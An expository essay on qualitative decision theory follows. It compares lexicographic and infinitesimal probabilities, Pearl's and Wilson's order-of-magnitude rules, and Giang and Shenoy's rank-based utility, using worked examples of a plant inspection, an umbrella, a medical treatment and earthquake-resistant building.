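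Much of the motivation for these rules comes from game theory. A player may be confident that an opponent won't make a certain move without ruling it out completely. As *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* explains, some refinements of Nash equilibrium require players to choose well even at points in the game they don't expect to reach. Ordinary expected utility gives no guidance there, because an event of probability 0 contributes nothing to the sum.

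Blume and colleagues illustrate the idea with a die. Under p₁, each of its six faces has probability 1/6. Under p₂, it lands on one of its twelve edges, each with probability 1/12. Bet x pays v dollars if the die shows a 1. Bet y pays one dollar if it shows a 2 or lands on any edge. When v is 1, the bets tie under p₁, and the agent prefers y because only y pays under p₂. If v is even slightly more than 1, the agent prefers x, and would do so even if y paid a million dollars on an edge, because p₂ matters only when the bets tie under p₁.

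For the plant, p₁ could give probability 1 to the world with a sound valve, p₂ to the world with a stuck valve and no explosion, and p₃ to the explosion. When inspection costs 1, running is better by 1 under p₁, so the operator runs the plant without considering p₂ or p₃. When inspection is free, the acts tie under p₁ and p₂, and the operator inspects because that is better under p₃. If each world appears in only one distribution, as here, the distribution's place on the list works like a rank for that world.

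But a lexicographic agent, unlike a likely dominance agent, weighs magnitudes within each distribution. If the operator thinks paint and solvent are equally likely to sell better, and the possible gains are the same, the two products tie under p₁. The possible explosion then breaks the tie in favour of paint.

The size of a loss can also become important as evidence comes in. Suppose p₂ instead covers both worlds with a stuck valve and gives the explosion a probability of 1 in 100. While the operator thinks the valve is sound, the explosion can only break ties. When the operator learns that the valve is stuck, they discard p₁, which gave a stuck valve probability 0, and p₂ moves to the top. Running the plant now has an expected loss of L/100, so the operator pays for the inspection if L is 1,000,000 but not if it is 50. An operator using the belief-only rule would run the plant in both cases.

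Blume and colleagues weaken the Archimedean axiom, which requires that if x is better than y and y is better than z, a gamble between x and z is better than y when the chance of z is small enough and worse than y when it is large enough. For the operator, x might be a normal day, y paying for an inspection and z an explosion. They keep this requirement only for comparisons within a single state. Their agent therefore treats a lottery with stated probabilities in the usual way, and pays 1 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that loses 1,000,000.

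If the operator thinks the explosion has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it belongs in p₁, and the lexicographic rule agrees with expected utility in the plant example. The rule neglects the explosion when someone moves it to a later distribution because it seems too unlikely to include in p₁. Moving it implies something much stronger, that the explosion is infinitely less likely than any outcome to which p₁ gives a positive probability.

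### Expected utility with infinitesimal probabilities

The list of distributions and the powers of ε describe the same thing if ε is infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number. As Halpern explains in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, a list of two distributions amounts roughly to a single probability, p₁ + εp₂. With three, let each world's probability be proportional to

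p₁ + εp₂ + ε²p₃.

Dividing by 1 + ε + ε² makes the probabilities sum to 1 without affecting which act is better. Now let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the amounts by which act f beats act g in expected utility under the three distributions, with a negative number where g does better. Overall, f's advantage is proportional to

a₁ + a₂ε + a₃ε².

If every utility is an ordinary finite number, then so are a₁, a₂ and a₃. Suppose a₁ is positive. The remaining terms are infinitesimal, so they can't cancel it, and f is better. If a₁ is negative, g is better for the same reason. If a₁ is 0, the advantage is ε × (a₂ + a₃ε), and the sign of a₂ decides unless it too is 0. Comparing expected utilities is therefore the same as consulting the distributions in order and using each later one only to break ties.

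In the plant example, if an explosion has probability ε² and an inspection costs c, running the plant has an advantage of c − Lε².

| Cost of inspecting | Choice when ε = 0.01 | Choice when ε is infinitesimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inspect if L is above 10,000 | Run for every finite L |
| 0.01 | Inspect if L is above 100 | Run for every finite L |
| 0 | Inspect | Inspect |

However low a positive real probability is, a large enough finite loss makes the inspection worth paying for. Only an infinitesimal probability makes the inspection not worth paying for whatever the finite loss, so calling a probability "very small" does not justify using the right-hand column.

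Blume and colleagues prove that preferences satisfying their axioms, in the version that takes every possible state into account, can be represented this way, with real-valued utilities and probabilities that may be infinitesimal. Halpern shows that the two forms are equivalent when there are finitely many worlds, but that infinitesimal probabilities are more general when there are infinitely many. He counts the two forms as equivalent if they always order real-valued payoffs the same way, so he assumes finite utilities. If the loss L could grow as a power of 1/ε, Lε² might not be infinitesimal, and the explosion could outweigh the cost of inspecting.

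### Free precautions and cheap ones

The strongest point in favour of these rules is that an agent who follows them takes precautions that have no downside. Blume and colleagues prove that if every possible state has a positive probability somewhere on the list, the agent never chooses an act that does worse than an alternative in some state and no better in any other. Their die could also land on a corner. If no distribution includes the corners, the agent ignores them even when choosing between bets that are otherwise identical. Adding a third distribution over the eight corners lets them break such ties. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014) takes a similar approach with Savage-style axioms, which reserve a probability of zero for the impossible event and allow other events to have infinitesimal probabilities.

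Refusing to pay for protection against an infinitely unlikely event isn't inconsistent either. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) generalises the theory of Bruno de Finetti, who required every gamble to have a fair price in real numbers. Removing the danger of an explosion has no such price for a lexicographic operator, because it is worth more than nothing but less than any positive amount. The paper drops de Finetti's requirement but keeps a version of his coherence test, under which an agent's accepted exchanges must not add up to a loss. It represents complete and coherent preferences by series in powers of ε, and compares two series by the first coefficient at which they differ.

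The test's strictness depends on what counts as a loss. De Finetti's version counts only a loss of at least some fixed amount in every state. Someone who treats a gamble on a possible explosion as worthless passes this version but fails a stricter one, which also counts being worse off in one state and no better off in any other. The belief-only operator, who may skip a free inspection, therefore fails the stricter test, while a lexicographic operator passes it if the explosion is anywhere on the list.

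But coherence doesn't make the refusal sensible. Suppose the loss from the inspection is only 0.001 and the loss from an explosion is 1,000,000. Running the plant still has an expected loss of 100, and an operator who follows the likely dominance rule, or who puts the explosion in a later distribution, accepts this to avoid a loss of 0.001. Real precautions nearly always take some money, time or attention, so a rule that favors precautions only when they are free will seldom be of much use.

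The inventors of likely dominance also saw problems. *Decision-making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* calls the resulting guidance "questionable". In *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, Dubois and Fargier say that some ordinal rules often fail to decide, while others are "too adventurous" because they focus on the most plausible states. The operator who suspends judgement about an explosion illustrates the first problem, and the operator who won't give up 0.001 to prevent one illustrates the second.

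One possible repair is to grade outcomes more coarsely. If the operator treats any loss of up to 1 as no loss, the inspection counts as free, and the operator inspects. But they then also inspect when an explosion would cause a loss of only 100. To inspect at 1,000,000 but not at 100, the operator would have to ignore the inspection's cost in one case and count it in the other, depending on the size of the danger. That would be weighing the cost against the danger, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

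## When an unlikely disaster counts in order-of-magnitude expected utility

An operator who has only ranks can still weigh the cost of an inspection against the danger of an explosion by expressing losses, like probabilities, as powers of ε. At ε = 0.01, an explosion of rank 2 has a probability of about ε², and a loss of 1,000,000 is 1/ε³. The expected loss is therefore about 1/ε, or 100, which is more than the inspection costs. Order-of-magnitude expected utility is this calculation done with only the exponents.

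### Pearl's rule

In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Pearl (2013) set out a rule of this kind, dating from 1993, to explain what people mean by advice such as "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". On Pearl's account, "you ought to do A if C" means that once you have observed C, doing A has a much higher expected utility than not doing it, by a factor of 1/ε.

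Each world gets a utility rank μ. If μ is +i, the world's utility is of order 1/ε^i. If μ is −i, its utility is of order −1/ε^i. A rank of 0 covers everything that is merely bearable. For each act, the agent works out two numbers:

n+ = the largest value of i − κ(the outcome has utility rank +i)

n− = the largest value of i − κ(the outcome has utility rank −i)

Here i ranges over all the orders of utility, and negative results are set to 0. The value of the act is n+ minus n−, unless the two numbers are equal and above 0, in which case Pearl calls the act ambiguous.

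A loss of order 1/ε^i with a probability of order ε^κ adds a term of order 1/ε^(i−κ) to the expected loss, because the probability is multiplied by the size of the loss. As ε shrinks, this term grows without limit if i is greater than κ, stays at an ordinary size if they are equal, and shrinks towards zero if i is smaller.

A disaster whose loss has order i counts when i exceeds the disaster's rank. At ε = 0.01, a disaster of rank 2 counts once the loss reaches 1 million, one of rank 3 at 100 million, and one of rank 5 at 1 trillion. A large enough loss makes any disaster of finite rank count, however firmly the agent disbelieves in it. But if ε is infinitesimal and every loss is finite, i is never above 0, so a disbelieved disaster can at most break ties.

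The agent therefore needs enough grades of utility. Pearl first derives the rule for a scale with only three grades, "very undesirable", "bearable" and "very desirable", which correspond to −1, 0 and +1. On that scale the worst disaster has order 1, so it counts only if its rank is 0, meaning the agent doesn't disbelieve it at all. An operator with this scale would ignore the explosion, just as the belief-only operator does.

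The ranks in the formula are those the agent would have after acting. This matters because an act and an observation can support different conclusions. If the operator hears that someone else has ordered an inspection, that may be a sign of a faulty valve, but the operator's own decision to order one is not. Pearl uses a diagram of causes and effects to distinguish acts from observations.

### Taking an umbrella

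Pearl's example has three propositions: it is cloudy, it rains, and you have an umbrella. Rain from a clear sky has rank 1, and every other combination has rank 0. Being caught in the rain without an umbrella has utility rank −1, and every other outcome has 0.

Suppose you see clouds. Rain now has rank 0, and so does being caught without an umbrella if you leave that to chance. This gives n− = 1 − 0 = 1, so doing nothing has a value of −1. If you take the umbrella, the bad outcome is impossible and the value is 0, so you ought to take it. This advice requires only that you might otherwise be without an umbrella, not that you believe you would be.

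On a clear day, rain has rank 1 and n− is 1 − 1 = 0, so both options have a value of 0 and the rule no longer favors taking the umbrella. But if you were carrying the only copy of a manuscript, getting soaked might have order 2. Then n− would be 2 − 1 = 1, and you ought to take the umbrella even under a clear sky. Neither the belief-only rule nor likely dominance can give this answer if the umbrella is any trouble to carry.

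The same calculation implies that if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain. Pearl points out that this advice is useless because the ranks contain no information about what you can control.

### The rule applied to the plant

In the plant example, losses of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 have orders 1, 2 and 3 at ε = 0.01. The explosion has rank 2, and the inspection's cost of 1 has order 0.

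| Loss from an explosion | i − κ | Pearl's value for running | Pearl's value for inspecting | Pearl's verdict | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | 0 | Either | Run |
| 10,000 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | Either | Either |
| 1,000,000 | 3 − 2 = 1 | −1 | 0 | Inspect | Inspect |

Unlike the belief-only rule and likely dominance, Pearl's rule requires the operator to inspect when an explosion would cause a loss of 1,000,000. When the loss is 100, the rule disregards the explosion, so it does not always guard against the worst outcome.

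If the loss is 100, however, the operator is indifferent even though running is better. Pearl's grade of 0 includes small gains, small losses and no change, so the 1 spent on the inspection doesn't affect the grade. This fits the original purpose, since saving 1 is hardly a reason to say that someone *ought* to run a plant. It is less satisfactory when the inspection is free, because with a loss of 100 both acts still have a value of 0, and the operator may skip the inspection.

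Changing the unit of utility changes the result. Suppose the operator counts losses in hundredths, so that the inspection costs 100 units and the smallest explosion costs 10,000. Inspecting then has a value of −1 and running a value of 0, so the operator runs the plant. With ordinary expected utility, a change of unit can't affect a choice.

### Wilson's calculus

Wilson's calculus, published two years after Pearl's rule, removes this dependence. It represents each quantity by a sign and a power of ε, writing (+, n) for a positive quantity of order ε^n and (−, n) for a negative one. Large losses have negative exponents. For example, a loss of 1,000,000 at ε = 0.01 is (−, −3).

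As with ranks, multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and adding two quantities leaves the one with the lower exponent. Signs multiply in the usual way. If both quantities in a sum have exponent n and their signs agree, the sum is the same pair. If their signs differ, the quantities might cancel partly or completely, so the sum is (±, n), which covers any positive, negative or zero quantity of order ε^n or smaller. To compare two acts, the agent subtracts one expected utility from the other and checks whether the result has a definite sign.

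For a loss of 100, running the plant gives

(+, 2) × (−, −1) = (−, 1).

Here the explosion has probability (+, 2) and causes a loss of (−, −1), and the other worlds add nothing, so running the plant has expected utility (−, 1). Inspecting has expected utility (−, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−, 1) + (+, 0) = (+, 0), which is positive, so the operator runs the plant.

For a loss of 10,000, both acts have a value of (−, 0) and their difference is (±, 0), which leaves the choice undetermined. For a loss of 1,000,000, running has a value of (−, −1), which is worse than (−, 0), so the operator inspects. Maximizing expected utility leads to the same choices in the two outer rows and also favors neither act in the middle row.

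Wilson's operator also takes free precautions, because (−, 1) is worse than exactly zero. An inspection that costs 0.001 is rated (−, 2), so the operator buys it even when the explosion would cost only 100, which makes the expected loss 0.01, or ten times the price of the inspection. More generally, removing a danger is worth a sure cost of order 1/ε^j when i − κ is greater than j.

### A mistake in Pearl's formula

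Wilson also found an error in how Pearl combines n+ and n−. Suppose two worlds both have rank 0, one with a utility rank of +4 and the other with −3. The expected utility is of order 1/ε⁴ − 1/ε³, which is of order 1/ε⁴ because the loss is negligible beside the gain. Pearl's formula gives a rank of 4 − 3 = 1, which corresponds to order 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, the expected utility is about 99 million, but Pearl's rank corresponds to about 100.

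Wilson concludes that Pearl can't have intended this, and proposes that the value be n+ if n+ is larger, −n− if n− is larger, and 0 if both are 0.

Pearl's original formula can also understate a disaster. Suppose running a plant brings a gain of 1,000,000, of order 3, but carries a rank-2 risk of losing a trillion, of order 6. Then n+ is 3 and n− is 6 − 2 = 4. Closing the plant brings a sure loss of 10,000, valued at −2. Pearl's formula values running the plant at 3 − 4 = −1, so the operator runs it, while Wilson's values it at −4, so the operator closes it. If the probability of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, running the plant has an expected utility of about −99 million, compared with −10,000 for closing it, so Wilson's answer is clearly right.

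### What the theorem guarantees

Wilson proves that the calculus yields every conclusion that follows from the orders of magnitude, and no others. A numerical reading of the ranks replaces each order with a definite quantity of that order, so an explosion of rank 2 might have a probability of ε², 3ε² or ε²/2. By Wilson's Theorem 3, the agent strictly prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility under every such reading.

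If the explosion would cost 1,000,000, the expected loss is a positive multiple of 1/ε on every reading, while the inspection's cost is always an ordinary number. The expected loss is therefore larger once ε is small enough, whatever the multiple. If the explosion would cost 10,000, some readings favour inspection and others don't, so the calculus does not rank inspecting against not inspecting.

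The condition "once ε is small enough" matters a great deal here, especially when there are many worlds. For a real plant, ε has a fixed value, and quantities of the same order can differ by a factor of almost 1/ε. Marinescu and Wilson (2012), in *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, convert actual probabilities into orders as Darwiche and Goldszmidt do, and give a utility u the order i for which 1/ε^i ≤ u < 1/ε^(i+1). At ε = 0.01, order 0 then covers any cost from 1 to just under 100.

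Suppose an inspection costs 50, and an explosion has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and would cost 1,000,000. The orders are the same as in the last row of the table, so the operator inspects. But the expected loss from an explosion is only 10, a fifth of the cost of the inspection.

With a single danger and a sure cost, this conversion can't produce the opposite mistake. If skipping the inspection ranks higher under the calculus, i − κ is less than j, the order of the inspection's cost. The loss is below 1/ε^(i+1) and its probability is at most ε^κ, so the expected loss is below 1/ε^(i+1−κ). That bound is at most 1/ε^j, which is at most the cost, so a definite recommendation to skip the inspection is always correct.

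The undecided cases are more dangerous. An explosion that would cost 900,000 has order 2, so at rank 2 it ties with an inspection that costs 1. If the explosion's probability is 1 in 10,000, its expected loss is 90. An operator who habitually runs the plant when the calculus doesn't decide between the options would accept that expected loss to save 1.

### Dangers hidden behind a larger stake

So far a normal day at the plant has had a utility of 0. Suppose the operator instead assigns 0 to a day when the plant stands idle. A normal day is then worth 20,000, a day with an inspection 19,999, and an explosion −1,000,000. Running has an expected utility of 19,898 and inspecting 19,999, so inspecting is still better by about 100.

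In Wilson's calculus the normal day now comes to (+, −2), while the explosion contributes (−, −1). The normal day wins the addition, and running comes to (+, −2). So does inspecting. The operator is left without a preference because the ordinary profit has drowned out the expected loss. (Pearl's uncorrected formula happens to get this case right, since it gives running 2 − 1 = 1 and inspecting 2.)

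This doesn't contradict Wilson's theorem, which allows the two options to have different numerical readings. A normal day could then be worth 20,000 if the operator runs the plant without inspecting it and 30,000 if the operator inspects it. Nobody would accept such a reading, but it is consistent with the orders of magnitude.

The operator can avoid the problem by taking the difference between the acts' utilities in each world before converting to orders of magnitude. This cancels the profit the acts share. Without an explosion, running is better by 1, which is (+, 0). With an explosion, running is worse by about a million, which is (−, −3). Weighting these by their probabilities and adding gives (+, 0) + (−, −1) = (−, −1), so the operator inspects.

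*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* describes a similar instability in a theory that allows infinite utilities and ignores relatively infinitesimal differences. Adding the same constant to every utility can change the agent's preferences, which the paper compares to the asymmetry between gains and losses that researchers have often found in people's choices.

A version without negative utilities does worse. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, grade outcomes by dissatisfaction, from 0 for the most desirable to infinity for the least desirable. An outcome of grade μ has a utility of order ε^μ. The value of an act is the lowest sum κ + μ among its outcomes, and lower values are better.

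Running the plant has a value of 0, because a normal day has rank 0 and grade 0. The explosion has a higher rank and a higher grade, so its sum is never the lowest, however bad it is. If the inspection's small cost leaves it at grade 0, the operator is indifferent. If the cost pushes it to grade 1, the operator refuses to pay. Fargier and colleagues prove that a program can find the best plan under this rule in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree. But when the zero of utility is at the worst outcome, a disaster appears only as a tiny reduction in the chance of something good, and the exponents don't record it.

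### When gains and losses tie

Taking differences doesn't help when a likely gain and an unlikely loss are of the same order in expected utility. Suppose the operator can shut the plant down for the day or run it for a gain of order 1, with a rank-2 risk of a loss of order 3. Then n+ is 1 − 0 = 1 and n− is 3 − 2 = 1, so running is ambiguous.

Expected utility handles such a case because it uses the coefficients that the ranks leave out. Suppose the probability of an explosion is 1 in 10,000.

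| Gain from running | Loss from an explosion | Expected utility of running | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000,000 | About +200 | Run |
| 150 | 5,000,000 | About −350 | Shut down |

Both rows have the same orders of magnitude, so no rule that uses only the orders can get both of them right.

Pearl suggests caution in the three-level version, where ambiguity means a serious possibility of either terrible disaster or enormous success. Pearl gives an ambiguous act the value −1 because people often say "ought" to steer someone away from such situations, as in "you ought to invest in something safer", but adds that other attitudes are "perfectly legitimate". An operator who applied this caution to the plant would shut it down in both rows, and even for a gain of 9,000 against an expected loss of 100, since 9,000 still has order 1. An operator with the opposite attitude would run it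 in both rows and would sometimes accept a large expected loss.

An agent facing certain ruin needs to be able to prefer an ambiguous option with much smaller stakes, and Wilson's calculus allows this. Suppose one option offers a gain of order 2 and a loss of order 2, both at rank 0, and the other is a sure loss of order 5. Under Pearl's rule, the first option is ambiguous and can't be ranked against the second. Wilson's calculus assigns them the values (±, −2) and (−, −5). The agent prefers the first because, even if it turns out badly, its expected loss is far smaller.

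### Putting the coefficients back

A program that must make a choice could fill in the missing coefficients. *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs*, which builds on Wilson's number system, converts a ranking into probabilities by assigning equal probability to worlds of equal rank and adjusting the terms so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the operator's three live possibilities, with ranks 0, 1 and 2, the formula gives probabilities of 1 − ε − ε², ε − ε² and 2ε². At ε = 0.01, the explosion has a probability of 1 in 5,000.

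The 2 in 2ε² comes from the number of ranks in use. If the operator merged the two worlds without an explosion into one, only ranks 0 and 2 would be in use, and the same formula would give the explosion a probability of ε², or 1 in 10,000. Suppose running the plant brings a gain of 150 and an explosion would bring a loss of 1,000,000. The expected loss is 200 with three worlds, so the operator shuts the plant down, but only 100 with two, so the operator runs it. The plant and the explosion's rank are the same in both cases, so the formula here breaks the tie using a detail of the description that has nothing to do with the danger.

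Marinescu and Wilson leave ties in place and measure how much they matter. They first use a textbook problem in which an oil prospector can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. The policy with the highest expected utility, 42.75, is to test and drill only if the result is encouraging. When they converted the numbers to orders at ε = 0.1, this policy tied for best with drilling without a test, which has an expected utility of 20. Four policies tied at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.001, nearly every quantity in the problem had order 0, and 128 policies tied.

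They then generated random problems with five decisions each. Most chance events in these problems had extreme probabilities, and the payoffs ranged from 1 to 100,000 in size. For each problem, they drew 100 policies at random from those the calculus rated best and compared them with the true optimum.

Policies that the calculus rated equally could differ greatly in expected utility. When every payoff was positive and ε was 0.5, the median policy of the 100 typically fell short of the optimum by less than 10%. The shortfall grew as ε shrank, though the best of the 100 was almost always nearly optimal. When half the payoffs were losses, the errors were much larger, and at ε = 0.05 and 0.005 they spread over two or three orders of magnitude.

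These results matter for rare catastrophes because a choice between a likely profit and an unlikely disaster always mixes gains and losses. The theorem rules out false preferences in the limit of small ε, but it doesn't guarantee a good choice when the agent picks at random from many tied options.

### A common scale for disbelief and loss

Subtracting κ from i makes sense only if one step of disbelief and one step of utility stand for the same factor. In *Arguing for Decisions*, a 1996 paper, Bonet and Geffner (2013) object that this is a very strong requirement. They point out that under Pearl's and Wilson's rules, a likely world of utility rank 1 is exactly as good as an unlikely world of utility rank 2. People who can say that one goal matters more than another may not know whether it matters one step more or three.

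They also object that the rules miss obvious preferences. Suppose an agent has a single goal, worth +1 if achieved and 0 if not. One act makes success likely. Another makes it only plausible, so that under this second act success and failure both have rank 0. The rules give both acts a value of 1, although anyone would choose the first. If failure is worth −1, the second act becomes ambiguous. The objection is fair, but the loss is limited, because going from an even chance to near-certainty only doubles the expected gain, and the rules ignore all factors of that size.

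In their own model, the agent ranks its goals by importance and sorts circumstances into likely, plausible and unlikely. It puts more important goals first but ignores unlikely possibilities. For example, if a strange dog might plausibly be aggressive, the agent stays away because avoiding injury matters more than satisfying its curiosity. If aggression is unlikely, the agent approaches, however much more important it is to avoid injury. The agent no longer needs a common scale, but it can't respond to an unlikely disaster.

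Bonet and Geffner illustrate the danger with a patient who will die without treatment. The only treatment has unpleasant side effects and probably won't work, so their model ranks doing nothing above treatment. That puts certain death above very likely death with side effects. They call this unreasonable and trace it to treating unlikely scenarios as impossible. Their model can detect that the decision is sensitive to a small change in plausibility, but it can't resolve the decision.

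Let death have order 3 and the side effects order 0, and let success have rank 1. If the patient computes each option separately, Wilson's calculus doesn't settle the choice either, since death has rank 0 with or without treatment and both options have expected utility (−, −3). If the patient instead computes the difference between the options, the chance of survival contributes (+, 1) × (+, −3) = (+, −2). This outweighs the (−, 0) from the side effects, so the patient takes the treatment. But this answer relies on knowing that death is three orders worse than the side effects. If it were only one order worse, the case would be undecided.

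Wilson offers a way to find a loss's order of magnitude. The agent imagines a bet that nearly always wins 1 and otherwise brings that loss, then asks how improbable losing must be for the bet to break even. If the answer is rank 3, the loss has order 3.

The order of a loss, i, is therefore the lowest degree of disbelief in the disaster at which the agent would accept the risk for a gain of 1. Under Pearl's condition, a disaster counts when i exceeds κ, meaning that the agent would need more disbelief than it has. For example, an operator who would need to disbelieve in a disaster to rank 3 before running the plant to save 1, but disbelieves in it only to rank 2, should inspect.

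Ranking the outcomes isn't enough for this comparison, because it leaves out what Fargier and Perny call the "interlacement" of plausibility and value.

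## Utilities measured by ranks: Giang, Shenoy and Spohn

An operator can put disbelief and loss on one scale by measuring both in ranks. If running the plant would become exactly as good as paying 1 for an inspection once the operator disbelieved in an explosion to rank 3, the inspection has a utility of 3. Giang and Shenoy (2013) build a theory of utility on this idea in *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs*, which dates from 2000. They derive utilities from the agent's preferences between gambles, whereas Pearl gives each world an order of utility directly.

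### Pairs of ranks

In this theory, a gamble is a list of outcomes, each with a rank, and at least one of the ranks is 0. Running the plant is a gamble with a normal day at rank 0 and an explosion at rank 2. A standard prospect, written (x, y), is a gamble with only two outcomes, the best at rank x and the worst at rank y. One of the two has to happen, so x or y must be 0.

An agent facing (0, 5) believes that it will get the best outcome and disbelieves in the worst to rank 5. At (0, 0) it suspends judgement, and at (5, 0) it believes that the worst is coming. From best to worst, the standard prospects run

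(0, ∞), ..., (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), ..., (∞, 0).

Spohn, who restated the theory in 2017, calls x the disutility of the prospect and y its utility. Ranking prospects by the single number y − x gives the same order.

### The six axioms

Giang and Shenoy model their axioms on a theorem from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences between gambles acts as if it maximised expected utility. Giang and Shenoy replace the probabilities with ranks.

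1. Outcomes: the agent can put all the outcomes in order, and the order is transitive.
2. Compound gambles: a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is as good as a single gamble with the ranks that ranking theory gives. For each outcome, the agent adds the ranks along every path that leads to it and takes the lowest total.
3. Substitution: replacing a prize with an equally good one leaves the value of a gamble unchanged.
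4. Quasi-continuity: every outcome is exactly as good as some standard prospect.
5. Gambles: the agent can also put all gambles in order, and that order is transitive too.
6. Monotonicity: the agent orders standard prospects as in the line above.

Quasi-continuity provides the common scale that likely dominance lacks. Paying 1 for an inspection is worse than a normal day and better than an explosion, so the axiom requires it to be equivalent to some standard prospect in between. That prospect can't be (0, ∞), which is equivalent to the normal day. An operator who would never risk an explosion to save 1, whatever finite rank the explosion has, therefore violates the axiom.

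Ranks are whole numbers, so the match is often only approximate. When an outcome falls between two standard prospects, Giang and Shenoy have the agent match it to one of them and treat it as equally good as that prospect.

Monotonicity keeps the theory from being purely cautious. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure loss of $1,000 and a gamble in which losing $1,000 and gaining $1,000,000 both have rank 0. The gamble is worth (0, 0) and the sure loss (∞, 0), so the agent gambles. Giang and Shenoy contrast this with a cautious axiom from possibility theory, under which the sure loss would be at least as good as the gamble.

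### The value of a gamble

From these axioms they prove that exactly one assignment of pairs represents the agent's preferences and satisfies the following formula. If outcome i has rank κᵢ and is worth (xᵢ, yᵢ), then

value of the gamble = (the lowest κᵢ + xᵢ, the lowest κᵢ + yᵢ).

The agent takes the two minimums separately, so they can come from different outcomes. The formula has the same structure as expected utility, with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of the sum.

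In the existence half of the proof, quasi-continuity and substitution let the agent replace every outcome in a gamble with its matching standard prospect. This gives a compound gamble that always ends in either the best or the worst outcome, and the second axiom reduces it to a single standard prospect. Monotonicity ensures that no other standard prospect is equally good.

Suppose an explosion at the plant would cause a loss of 1,000,000 and a leak a loss of 10,000. At ε = 0.01, a sure leak is as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion, so its utility is (0, 1). If the leak and the explosion both have rank 2, the calculation for running the plant is as follows:

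| Outcome | Rank | Pair | Pair plus rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 0 | (0, ∞) | (0, ∞) |
| Leak | 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Explosion | 2 | (∞, 0) | (∞, 2) |

The lowest disutility is 0 and the lowest utility is 2, so running the plant is worth (0, 2). The utility of 2 comes from the explosion, because the leak's total is higher.

### When the worst outcome counts

Suppose a sure outcome is worth (0, 5), and the alternative is a gamble that brings the best outcome unless an event of rank k happens, in which case it brings the worst. The gamble is worth (0, k). The agent takes the sure outcome if k is 4, gambles if k is 6, and is indifferent if k is 5. The agent therefore guards against a catastrophe whenever its degree of disbelief in the catastrophe is below the threshold set by the value of the sure outcome, which here is 5.

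In the original plant example, with no leak, running the plant is worth (0, 2) however large the loss L from an explosion is, because an explosion is the worst outcome in every row. The size of the loss affects the value of the inspection instead. An inspection that costs 1 is exactly as good as running the plant when the probability of an explosion is 1/L.

| Loss from an explosion | Break-even probability | Value of inspecting | Value of running | Better act |
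|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | Run |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | Either |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | Inspect |

Expected utility gives the same verdicts in all three rows. A free inspection is worth (0, ∞), so the operator always accepts it here. An inspection that costs 0.001 is worth (0, 4) when the loss is 1,000,000, so the operator buys that too. Counting losses in hundredths changes nothing, because the best and worst outcomes fix the scale. Fixing the scale this way avoids the problem with units in Pearl's rule.

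The verdicts are also fairly safe at an ordinary value of ε. When the choice is between a sure cost and a single danger, the operator compares the rank of the actual probability with the rank of the break-even probability. A higher rank always means a lower probability, so a definite preference is always correct. The only errors are ties, such as the one Wilson's calculus also produces when an explosion would cause a loss of 900,000.

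### Why one number is not enough

The reason for using pairs becomes clearer if ordinary utility runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A standard prospect then has an expected utility equal to the probability of the best outcome, which has order x. Its shortfall from the best outcome equals the probability of the worst, which has order y. For a gamble with probabilities pᵢ and utilities uᵢ,

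expected utility = the sum of pᵢuᵢ, which has order min(κᵢ + xᵢ), and

shortfall = the sum of pᵢ(1 − uᵢ), which has order min(κᵢ + yᵢ).

Every term in both sums is positive or zero, so no terms cancel. Giang and Shenoy carry out the first calculation to show that their formula agrees with expected utility. Applying the same algebra to the shortfall gives the second.

An agent that kept only x would follow the rule that grades outcomes by dissatisfaction alone, which misses the explosion. The shortfalls of running and inspecting differ in order, and y records them.

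The pairs also help at the other end of the scale, as with the patient whose only treatment will probably fail. Death is again three orders worse than the side effects. Death without treatment is worth (3, 0), because it is slightly better than death with side effects. Treatment is worth (1, 0), because recovery has rank 1, so the patient chooses treatment. Wilson's calculus reaches that answer only if the patient first takes the difference between the two options.

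### Building in an earthquake zone

Giang and Shenoy illustrate the theory with a homeowner deciding how strong an earthquake her house should withstand. They measure earthquakes on the Mercalli scale, which grades the effects of shaking from 0 for no earthquake to 12 for total damage. To justify avoiding probabilities, they quote the US Geological Survey's statement that scientists have never predicted a major earthquake. But estimating how often earthquakes happen doesn't require predicting any particular one, which weakens this justification.

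The homeowner believes with firmness 1 that an intensity-4 earthquake will occur while she owns the house. The table gives the published ranks and pairs, with the sums worked out.

| Intensity | Rank | Pair | Pair plus rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (0, ∞) | (4, ∞) |
| 1 | 3 | (0, 7) | (3, 10) |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 2) | (2, 4) |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 5 | 1 | (3, 0) | (4, 1) |
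| 6 | 2 | (4, 0) | (6, 2) |
| 7 | 2 | (6, 0) | (8, 2) |
| 8 | 3 | (9, 0) | (12, 3) |
| 9 | 4 | (11, 0) | (15, 4) |
| 10 | 5 | (14, 0) | (19, 5) |
| 11 | 6 | (18, 0) | (24, 6) |
| 12 | 7 | (21, 0) | (28, 7) |

The lowest disutility is 1, from intensity 3, and the lowest utility is 0, from intensity 4. The situation is therefore worth (1, 0), which falls between an earthquake of intensity 3 and one of intensity 4.

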